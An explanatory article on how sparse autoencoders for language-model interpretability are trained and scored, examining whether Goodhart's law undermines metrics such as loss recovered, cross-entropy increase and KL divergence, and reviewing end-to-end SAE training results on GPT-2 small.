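# Goodhart's Law in Sparse Autoencoder Evaluation

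## How sparse autoencoders are trained and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) dates the first SAEs on small language models to late 2023. By the end of 2024, Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind to Gemma 2.

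Judging the quality of a trained SAE has proved hard. A common method is to replace the language model's original activations with the SAE's output and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Some researchers also train SAEs on this measure or a closely related one. This raises a concern known as Goodhart's law, because a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. How serious the concern is depends on what the scores measure, which in turn depends on how an SAE works.

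### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that takes little compute to run. It has 768 numbers per token at each of its 12 layers. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

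Looking at the text that makes a single neuron fire is a poor way to interpret a language model's activations, because many neurons fire for unrelated kinds of text. Shu and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis is the standard explanation for why a neuron's behaviour looks like a jumble. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) describes a version in which a network with $n$ numbers in its activation represents far more than $n$ concepts, each as a fixed direction in $n$-dimensional space. At most $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the concept directions have to overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up a little of the others. The network can tolerate this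 because very few of the concepts are present in any given token. On this view, a neuron is one axis that happens to cut across many concept directions, so it responds to many concepts.

If the hypothesis is right, the goal is to find a large set of directions, only a few of which are in use at once. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that the search could be worthwhile even if the hypothesis is partly wrong, since a faithful and sparse description that people can interpret would still be useful.

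### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The $W$ and $b$ terms are weights and offsets learned during training. Each of the $M$ units, called a latent, has an activity level $f_i(x)$ that depends on the token and a direction $d_i$ that is the same for every token. These directions form the dictionary, which usually has many times more directions than the activation has numbers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) started with 46,080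 latents for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers.

A feature is a property that the language model itself represents or uses, whether or not any SAE has found it. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may match a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or nothing much. Older papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without evidence that a latent matches a feature of the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) switched to "latent" for the learned directions in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for Gemma 2, to distinguish the two.

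The distinction would matter less if researchers could compare what an SAE finds with a list of the model's true features. In toy networks they can, because the experimenter builds in the features, and Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs recovered them. GPT-2 learned its features during training, which adjusted the weights until the model predicted text well but produced no list of those features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE evaluations, gives this lack of ground-truth labels as the reason researchers train SAEs on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one they want.

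The standard proxy is the local loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activity levels, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. This training is local because the formula involves only one layer of the language model.

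Researchers want to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so gradient descent, which needs a smooth slope to follow, cannot minimise it directly. The sum of activity levels is a smooth substitute, but it has two side effects. First, training could halve the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ by halving every activity level and doubling the length of every direction, so researchers hold each direction at length one. Second, the penalty pushes activity levels below their correct values, which is called shrinkage. If a single latent has exactly the right direction and a correct activity of 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$. The SAE is therefore trained towards half the correct activity, even though $f = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

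Much of the work on SAE design since 2024 has tried to remove the substitute penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into one part that selects the active latents and another that estimates their strength, and apply the penalty only to the first. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues use a JumpReLU, which keeps a latent off until it passes a learned threshold, and penalise the number of active latents with an approximate gradient.

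### What the scores measure

The simplest score for sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. In a TopK SAE, L0 equals $k$ by construction.

For accuracy at the SAE's own layer, researchers usually report explained variance, or its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

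Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so an SAE that always outputs the average scores zero and a perfect one scores 100%.

A high percentage of variance explained can hide large reconstruction errors. Some language models produce massive activations, a few enormous values in a few positions, which can put nearly all of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then score close to 100% by reconstructing that direction alone. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. The dominant direction accounted for all but roughly a thousandth of the variance, and the SAEs missed 33% of that remainder, which contains the rest of the content.

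A more basic limitation of explained variance is that it treats errors of the same size alike, whether or not later layers depend on the lost information. So researchers also splice the SAE into the language model. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and examine the predictions.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. The cross-entropy increase is the loss with the SAE spliced in minus the loss without it. Braun and colleagues measured a loss of 3.139 for GPT-2 small, which rose by 0.145 with a locally trained SAE at layer 6 with an L0 of 69.4. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token therefore fell from about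 4.3% to about 3.7%.

Higher explained variance does not always come with a smaller increase in cross-entropy loss. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, an early public release, reports both metrics for SAEs at every layer of the model, whose original loss on the release's text was 3.3. The SAE at layer 3 explained 97.0% of the variance and raised the loss to 3.48, while the SAE at layer 8 explained 92.6% and raised it slightly less, to 3.45. The comparison is rough because the two SAEs are at different layers and differ in L0.

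Reconstruction error and the increase in cross-entropy agree much more closely within one layer and at one sparsity level. Gao and colleagues varied only the size of their SAEs and found that the cross-entropy increase followed reconstruction error along a clean power law. The relation no longer held when they changed $k$ after training.

KL divergence is the other common measure at the output. With $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $\hat{p}$ for those after splicing,

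$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \hat{p}) = \sum_{t} p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text, so a splice that reshuffles the model's other guesses leaves it untouched, and a lucky error can even lower it. KL divergence compares the whole set of probabilities with the original ones and is zero only when the two are identical. That makes it the more natural target when the aim is to preserve what the model does, mistakes included, and it is the quantity that Braun and colleagues put in place of local reconstruction error in what they call end-to-end training.

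### Loss recovered and its flattering scale

An increase of 0.145 means little to most readers, and a percentage looks friendlier. Loss recovered supplies one by comparing the SAE with a crude form of vandalism, zero ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the whole activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

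Zeroing the activation scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

Suppose that zero ablation raises GPT-2 small's loss to 12. This is plausible, since a uniform guess over the model's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. The SAE from Braun and colleagues would then score $1 - 0.145/(12 - 3.139)$, or about 98.4%, which sounds like an almost perfect copy.

The problem with this score is its denominator, the increase in loss when the residual stream is set to zero. The later layers receive everything the earlier ones have computed through that stream, so zeroing it leaves them with nothing to work on, and almost any SAE looks good by comparison. With the same numbers, an SAE that raised the loss by 0.886 would still recover 90%, although the model's typical probability for the correct token would have dropped from 4.3% to 1.8%. People who trained SAEs noticed this problem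 early. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for the public release above, warns that the score inflates apparent quality and that the zero baseline made more sense in its original use, on the output of a single MLP sublayer (one of the blocks that add to the residual stream). Removing one such output usually does limited damage, so an SAE there is measured against a smaller gap.

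The score for the same SAE also depends on the choice of baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis (2025)* reports loss recovered for GPT-2 small against zero ablation and against mean ablation, which substitutes the average activation. An SAE with 768 latents scored 91.5% against zero ablation and 87.6% against mean ablation, while one with 98,304 latents scored 98.0% and 97.0%. The percentages also make a large improvement look modest, since the larger SAE's shortfall against zero ablation was 2 points, about a quarter of the smaller SAE's 8.5.

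Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative measure based on training compute. A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so researchers can plot loss against compute for a given model family. They score an SAE by inserting it into the model, measuring the resulting loss, and using the curve to find how much compute a model trained from scratch would need to reach that loss. Their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

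The two figures are compatible because the last improvements in a model's loss are small and take a lot of compute. Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0 and a zero-ablation loss of 13, and its loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. The same kind of model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.24, which is 97.8% "recovered" against the same zero baseline. We should therefore expect a percentage in the high nineties even from a model that has lost a great deal.

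The compute measure also has limits. It needs a reliable scaling curve for the model family, which few people outside the company that trained the models have. It also measures only prediction, so a score of 10% does not mean that the SAE found 10% of the features.

These are problems of scale, separate from Goodhart's law. For a fixed model, layer, baseline and test text, loss recovered falls linearly as the cross-entropy increase grows, so both measures rank any group of SAEs in the same order. Loss recovered misleads about how far an SAE is from perfect, even if nobody has trained or chosen an SAE with the score in mind. Reporting the raw increase or the equivalent compute fixes this. Changing the units does not address Goodhart's law, which can make the ranking itself unreliable because the SAE with the lower loss may no longer have the better features.

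### Sparsity against fidelity

Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy have to be judged together because either is easy to achieve alone. An SAE with no active latents is as sparse as possible but carries no information about the activation. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$ and plot a fidelity score (explained variance, cross-entropy increase or loss recovered) against L0. A new method is considered better if its curve shows better fidelity than the old one at every L0, which the literature calls a Pareto improvement.

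Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs by plotting L0 against loss recovered for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Since a Gated SAE can take up to 50% more compute to train, they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Gated SAEs still did better, needing about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. They also ran a small blind study in which people rated the latents for interpretability, but the results were inconclusive about which kind was more interpretable. Gao and colleagues argued for TopK with similar plots, one using reconstruction error and the other using the language model's loss after splicing in the SAE's reconstruction. TopK's lead over earlier methods was larger on the second.

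The plot became popular partly because the alternatives were slow or inconclusive, and partly because the loss after splicing seemed closer to what people wanted to measure. The early GPT-2 release makes this reasoning explicit. Its SAEs were trained on squared error and a sparsity penalty, but the goal was to keep the information the model needs and to produce latents useful for interpretation. The release called cross-entropy loss and L0 "better proxies" for those goals. At that point, cross-entropy loss was a separate check, since the SAEs had not been trained on it.

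In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity had "dominated recent SAE development", with interpretability results often inconclusive or secondary. They regard a good trade-off curve as necessary but not sufficient. In an extreme case that Gao and colleagues also mention, an SAE with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 but reveal nothing about how the model is organised.

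Large public releases still use the same scores. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used the cross-entropy increase as their primary measure of fidelity and the fraction of variance unexplained as their secondary one, and plotted both against L0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor for Gemma 3, keeps all three and adds how often each latent fires and an automated interpretability score. To compute that score, a language model writes a description of a latent, then uses it to predict which texts activate the latent. Both reports say that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for seven Qwen models. Its training section gives the dictionary sizes and an L0 of 50 or 100, but no reconstruction or loss score. The report instead supports the SAEs with applications such as steering the model's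 output and detecting toxic text.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes a few SAEs that McDougall and colleagues first trained locally and then fine-tuned on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence at the model's output. For those SAEs, the loss after splicing is no longer a separate check.

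## Goodhart's law and the argument against scoring on the training objective

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that those involving the measures chosen as targets seemed to break down worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, he said in what he calls a "humorous, throwaway line" that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes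 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The slogan is too general to settle any question about SAEs. Researchers train language models on cross-entropy loss and also evaluate them by it, usually without trouble. Whether targeting a measure makes it unreliable depends on how the measure diverges from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

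### Which variants apply to SAEs

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Anyone who selects by an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. Regressional Goodhart applies whenever someone picks an SAE by its score, even if no SAE was trained on that score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a field that advances through small comparisons between designs, with later work building on whichever variant won. Selection therefore happens across papers as well as within a training run.

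In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the range people have observed but stops tracking it further out. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses basketball as an example. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Researchers first learned how cross-entropy relates to good latents from SAEs trained on a local objective. Training on KL divergence at the output can produce SAEs unlike any of those, and the same relationship may not hold for them.

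Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. Gao and colleagues deliberately did something similar while studying shrinkage. They took trained SAEs, froze the directions and the choice of active latents on each token, and re-optimised only the activity levels. In ReLU SAEs, reconstruction error and cross-entropy improved noticeably. More accurate activity levels are useful for some purposes, but the SAE had found no new features.

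Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. *Goodhart Taxonomy* regards it as the main mechanism behind the original law, since people change their behaviour when a policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained against an imperfect learned score, set this variant aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the score strategically. An SAE has no aims and no knowledge of how it will be scored, so the only agents with something to gain are the researchers.

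### How far to trust a high score

The regressional case has a simple mathematical form. Let $V$ be the true value of an SAE's features and $M$ its score, with the sign arranged so that higher is better for both. Manheim and Garrabrant's model is

$$M = V + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed error. Suppose also that the error is independent of $V$ and has mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and that $V$ is normal across the SAEs someone might train, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_V^2$. Once we have seen a score $m$, the probability density of $V$ is proportional to

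$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_V^2} - \frac{(m-v)^2}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $v$, so this is another normal distribution and its mean sits at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu)$$

The fraction is less than one, so the expected value is closer to the mean than the score is. With zero means and equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an SAE that scores 2 has an expected value of 1 and an expected error of 1.

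This shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. An SAE that scores 2 is still more likely to be better than one that scores 1, with a probability of about 69% if both variances equal 1. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that someone who faces only regressional error should still choose the option with the highest score, but expect less from it than the score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that this kind of irreducible error may not be what the law is about. If it were the only problem with SAE scores, there would be little reason to object to using them.

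But this result depends heavily on two of the assumptions, one of which is that the errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with other error distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme error. Checking the error's tail for real SAEs would require knowing $V$, which nobody can observe.

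The other assumption is that the error has nothing to do with how somebody made the SAE. Suppose that training on the score adds an amount $b$ to it without adding any value. The expected value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-b-\mu)$$

With zero means and equal variances as before, and $b = 1.5$, an SAE that was trained on the score and reached 2 has an expected value of 0.25. A second SAE that was not trained on the score and reached 1 has an expected value of 0.5, so the SAE with the lower score has the higher expected value. If both had been trained on the score and gained the same $b$, the original ranking would hold.

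### Overfitting, poor proxies and unfair comparisons

People who invoke Goodhart's law against SAE scores can mean several different things, and the remedies differ.

People who make this argument may mean overfitting, where the SAE fits accidents of the particular text it trained on. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* counts overfitting as an instance of the law. Scoring the SAE on held-out text fixes this. *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains that this works because held-out data is a second proxy whose error is independent of the error in the first, so one can optimise on one set and get an unbiased estimate from the other. Overfitting is probably not a large problem for SAEs. Braun and colleagues increased the training text for their locally trained SAEs from 400,000 samples to 800,000 and saw no noticeable improvement, which would be surprising if the smaller set had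 left much room for overfitting.

A poor proxy is a different problem, and testing on new text does not solve it. Suppose an SAE keeps the cross-entropy low by using directions that the language model itself does not use. It will probably do the same on text it has never seen, so its held-out score will be excellent. That score measures the loss correctly, but a low loss does not show that the SAE has found the model's features, and a larger test set only measures the loss more precisely. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on text from the training distribution, which can rule out a lucky sample but cannot show that the latents match features.

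A comparison is also unfair when one method was trained on the score and the other was not. Braun and colleagues compare SAEs trained on KL divergence with SAEs trained on reconstruction error, and their main measure of accuracy is the cross-entropy increase. Their result about predictions is sound. As evidence about features, it has the problem of the unknown $b$, since only the SAEs trained on KL divergence had the chance to gain it. Scoring both on reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer would instead favor the SAEs trained on reconstruction error.

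Comparisons between TopK and Gated SAEs on cross-entropy avoid this problem because both train locally, but they can still be unfair in other ways. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing reconstruction error across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach and people train SAEs to obtain the latents, not the reconstructions.

### How close the score is to the loss

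The unfairness is greatest when the score and the training loss are the same quantity. This happens when an SAE is trained on reconstruction error and scored on explained variance, which is reconstruction error rescaled. Shu and colleagues call reconstruction and sparsity natural metrics because the training loss enforces them. They classify both as "structural metrics", which assess whether an SAE behaves as intended during training. A score identical to the loss is fine for that purpose, but using it to argue that the latents are good is a problem.

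KL divergence and the cross-entropy increase are nearly the same quantity. At one position in a text, let $q(t)$ be the probability that the text continues with token $t$. As before, $p$ is the original model's prediction and $\hat{p}$ the prediction with the SAE spliced in. The expected cross-entropy increase is

$$\sum_t q(t)\big[-\log \hat{p}(t)\big] - \sum_t q(t)\big[-\log p(t)\big] = \sum_t q(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}$$

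If the original model had sampled the text from its own predictions, $q$ would equal $p$, and the right-hand side would be exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat{p})$. The cross-entropy increase would then equal the KL divergence in expectation, but it could be higher or lower on any single token.

People wrote most of the text that researchers use, and a model's predictions do not match it perfectly. Splitting $q$ into $p$ and the remainder gives

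$$\text{expected increase} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat{p}) + \sum_t \big(q(t)-p(t)\big)\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}$$

The extra term combines the original model's mistakes, $q-p$, with the changes the SAE makes. It is negative when those changes correct the mistakes. For example, the model might give each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 when the text uses them 80% and 20% of the time. If the SAE shifts the prediction to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence from the original prediction is small, at 0.02, and the cross-entropy falls by 0.10, an improvement.

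If inserting the SAE lowers the model's loss, loss recovered exceeds 100%. *C²R* (2026), which adds a training penalty meant to reduce the splitting of features across latents, explains that a loss recovered of 100% or more means the model predicts at least as well with the SAE as without it. The paper sensibly also reports KL divergence, which is never negative.

Over a large body of text, the extra term averages out to about zero if the SAE's changes are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Training on KL divergence gives an SAE no credit for correcting those mistakes, because the target is $p$, mistakes included. The cross-entropy increase of such an SAE is therefore close to its own training loss measured on new text. (Braun and colleagues write the divergence with the spliced prediction first. When the two predictions are close, the order makes little difference.)

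Reconstruction error is a more distant relative. Let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the SAE's error on one activation. If the error is small, the KL divergence at that token's position is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat{p}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. The reconstruction error is just $\delta^{\top}\delta$, which counts every direction equally. Suppose the sensitivity is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An error of 0.1 in the sensitive direction costs 0.05 in KL divergence. An error of 0.5 in the other costs only 0.0125, although its squared size is 25 times as large.

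How far reconstruction error and the cross-entropy increase diverge depends on where an SAE makes its errors. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with the same L0 of 128 and found that, at a given reconstruction error, TopK SAEs led to a lower cross-entropy loss than SAEs with other activation functions. The cross-entropy increase is therefore a partial check on a locally trained SAE, because it carries some information that the training loss does not, but it is hardly a check on an end-to-end SAE.

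### The argument in four premises

The case against scoring an SAE on its own training objective can be put like this:

1. The score is a proxy for the quality of the features.
2. Some dictionaries score better without having better features.
3. Training on the score finds such dictionaries.
4. The score alone cannot distinguish them from dictionaries that score better because their features are better.

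If all four hold, a better score from an SAE that trained on it is not, by itself, good evidence of better features.

The argument against scoring on the training objective assumes that the score is a proxy. Gao and colleagues accept this for the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, writing that the end goal is to find features that are useful for applications. Braun and colleagues disagree because they hold that explaining more of a network's performance is part of what makes an explanation good. If they are right, the score is partly the goal itself, and the rest of the argument is weaker.

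An unlimited dictionary can score well with poor features by giving every activation its own latent. Whether this also happens at realistic sizes is an empirical question. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs on synthetic data that explained around 70% of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

I think the premise that carries most of the weight is the one about what training finds.

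Bad dictionaries that score well are a problem only if gradient descent finds them. Learning the model's true features might be the easiest way to lower the loss, in which case training on the score would be a very good way to find them. Goodhart's law doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to test whether training on the score leads to bad dictionaries, and the answer could differ between training methods.

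The last premise needs less support. The loss is a single number, and two SAEs can reach the same number in different ways, so the loss alone is not enough to tell how an SAE reached it.

An improved score is evidence of better features only to the extent that it is more likely when the features are better than when they are not. In an example with invented figures, a new method has a 50% chance of finding better features. If it trains locally, the cross-entropy improves 80% of the time when the features are better and 20% of the time when they are not, so an improvement raises the probability of better features from 50% to 80%. If it instead trains on KL divergence, the cross-entropy improves 95% of the time when the features are better and 90% of the time when they are not, so the same improvement raises the probability only to about 51%.

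In this example, a good score raises the chance that the second method has better features from 50% to 51%, so it doesn't imply that they are worse. A bad score would be more informative. If an SAE does badly on the score it was trained on, the chance that it has better features drops from 50% to a third.

### What makes a metric independent

To tell whether a sparse autoencoder has learned better features or only lowered its training loss, evaluators need a metric that would give different results in the two cases. Three tests are useful for checking whether a metric is independent in this sense.

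**The metric shares no term with the loss.** Explained variance fails this test for a local SAE, and KL divergence fails it for an end-to-end SAE. The increase in cross-entropy is not literally a term in the end-to-end loss, but it should fail too, because the derivation above shows that it equals the KL divergence plus a term that tends to be small. Downstream reconstruction error, the squared difference that the inserted SAE causes in later layers, fails for any SAE whose loss included it.

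A metric should not change while the latents stay fixed, meaning that each latent keeps its direction and fires on the same tokens. Reconstruction error and cross-entropy both fail this test, because both changed when Gao and colleagues re-optimised only the latents' activity levels. A metric based on which texts activate a latent would not have changed.

A good evaluation uses information that was not available in training. Human labels for the concepts in a text and the list of true features in a synthetic dataset both qualify. Held-out text from the same source as the training data hardly qualifies, because it provides more of the same kind of information.

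How independent a metric is of the training objective depends on how the SAE was trained. For example, a metric might remove one latent at a time and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Local training never uses those predictions, so the metric provides new information about a local SAE. End-to-end training backpropagates through the model's later layers, so it already favours latents that affect the output. The metric is therefore a weaker check on end-to-end SAEs, and using it to compare the two kinds brings back some of the unfairness of scoring on the training objective.

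A metric can also be independent but useless. For example, the number of latents that fire mostly on French text would pass all three tests but reveal very little about an SAE's quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* therefore sets other requirements, including that a metric should give the same SAE the same score whatever the random seed, and that scores should rise during training. An SAE's training loss would normally do well on both, so these requirements can expose a noisy metric but cannot replace the tests of independence.

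## End-to-end training and its authors' defence

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training in 2024. Most of the team worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They knew their method trained SAEs on nearly the same quantity that other researchers used to evaluate them, and they argued that this was right.

### The case against reconstruction error

They argue that local training has the wrong goal. Reconstruction error rewards an SAE for capturing whatever varies a lot in the activations, and the network may make little use of some of that variation. The SAE could then describe the structure of the text instead of the network's computation.

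This wouldn't matter if a network built its activations from a small, finite set of features. The SAE would have room for all of them, so minimising reconstruction error would find the important ones along with the rest. In practice, larger SAEs keep dividing features into narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Because there is always more detail to reconstruct, a dictionary of fixed size may fill up with detail that the network barely uses. Braun and colleagues suspect that this explains why, in earlier work on circuits of SAE latents, much of the effect on the network's performance came from the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

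Local training also tends to neglect features that take small values in the activation but strongly influence the output, as Olmo, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Features that Make a Difference*. Apollo Research's later post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, extends this criticism to all methods that study a layer's activations in isolation. It claims that such methods will probably find features of the activations, which are not the same as features of the model.

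Braun and colleagues instead want SAEs to learn functionally important features, which they define as those important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. An SAE that prioritises these features should preserve the network's performance with fewer latents active on each token and fewer latents overall. The definition concerns the network's outputs on ordinary text and places no condition on how the network computes them.

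### Three losses

The team compared three kinds of SAE with the same encoder and decoder, so that only the loss differed. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the original activation at layer $l$, where the SAE sits, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ the SAE's output. The baseline uses the usual local loss, whose sparsity term is $\phi \lVert f \rVert_1$, where $\phi$ is the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the length of the activation.

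The end-to-end loss replaces the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the prediction with the SAE spliced in, $\hat{p}$, and the original prediction, $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\Vert\, p) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1$$

End-to-end training keeps the language model's weights frozen. An earlier method, codebook features, trained the model and its dictionary together, so the dictionary describes a model that has adapted to it.

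The end-to-end loss has no reconstruction term, so $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ can be anything that the later layers turn into the right prediction. Braun and colleagues saw the danger in this. An SAE might learn a latent that exploits some operation in a later layer which the network normally leaves idle or uses for another purpose. Their third loss is meant to make that less likely by also comparing the activations at every later layer:

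$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p} \,\Vert\, p) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ in the run with the SAE, and $\beta_l$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, leaving out layer $l$ itself so that the SAE can still drop content that later layers don't need. The team set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, and did not tune this loss much.

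### What the score showed on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained each SAE on 400,000 samples of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. They chose most of the design details to suit the local SAEs and then reused them for the other two types, so the set-up didn't favour their own method. They varied the sparsity coefficient and examined more closely the SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases. They counted a latent as live if it fired at least once over 500,000 tokens.

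| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
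| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end + downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE did about as little damage to the model's predictions as the local SAE, but used 27.5 active latents per token instead of 69.4. When compared at the same L0, anywhere between 50 and 300, both new kinds of SAE increased cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. Results were similar on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, though the team ran fewer experiments on it.

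End-to-end training takes longer because every step has to run the rest of the language model. At layer 6 the local SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes on one GPU, and the end-to-end SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes. Extra compute doesn't explain the gap in the score, because enlarging the local SAE's dictionary from 60 to 100 times the length of the activation brought no noticeable improvement.

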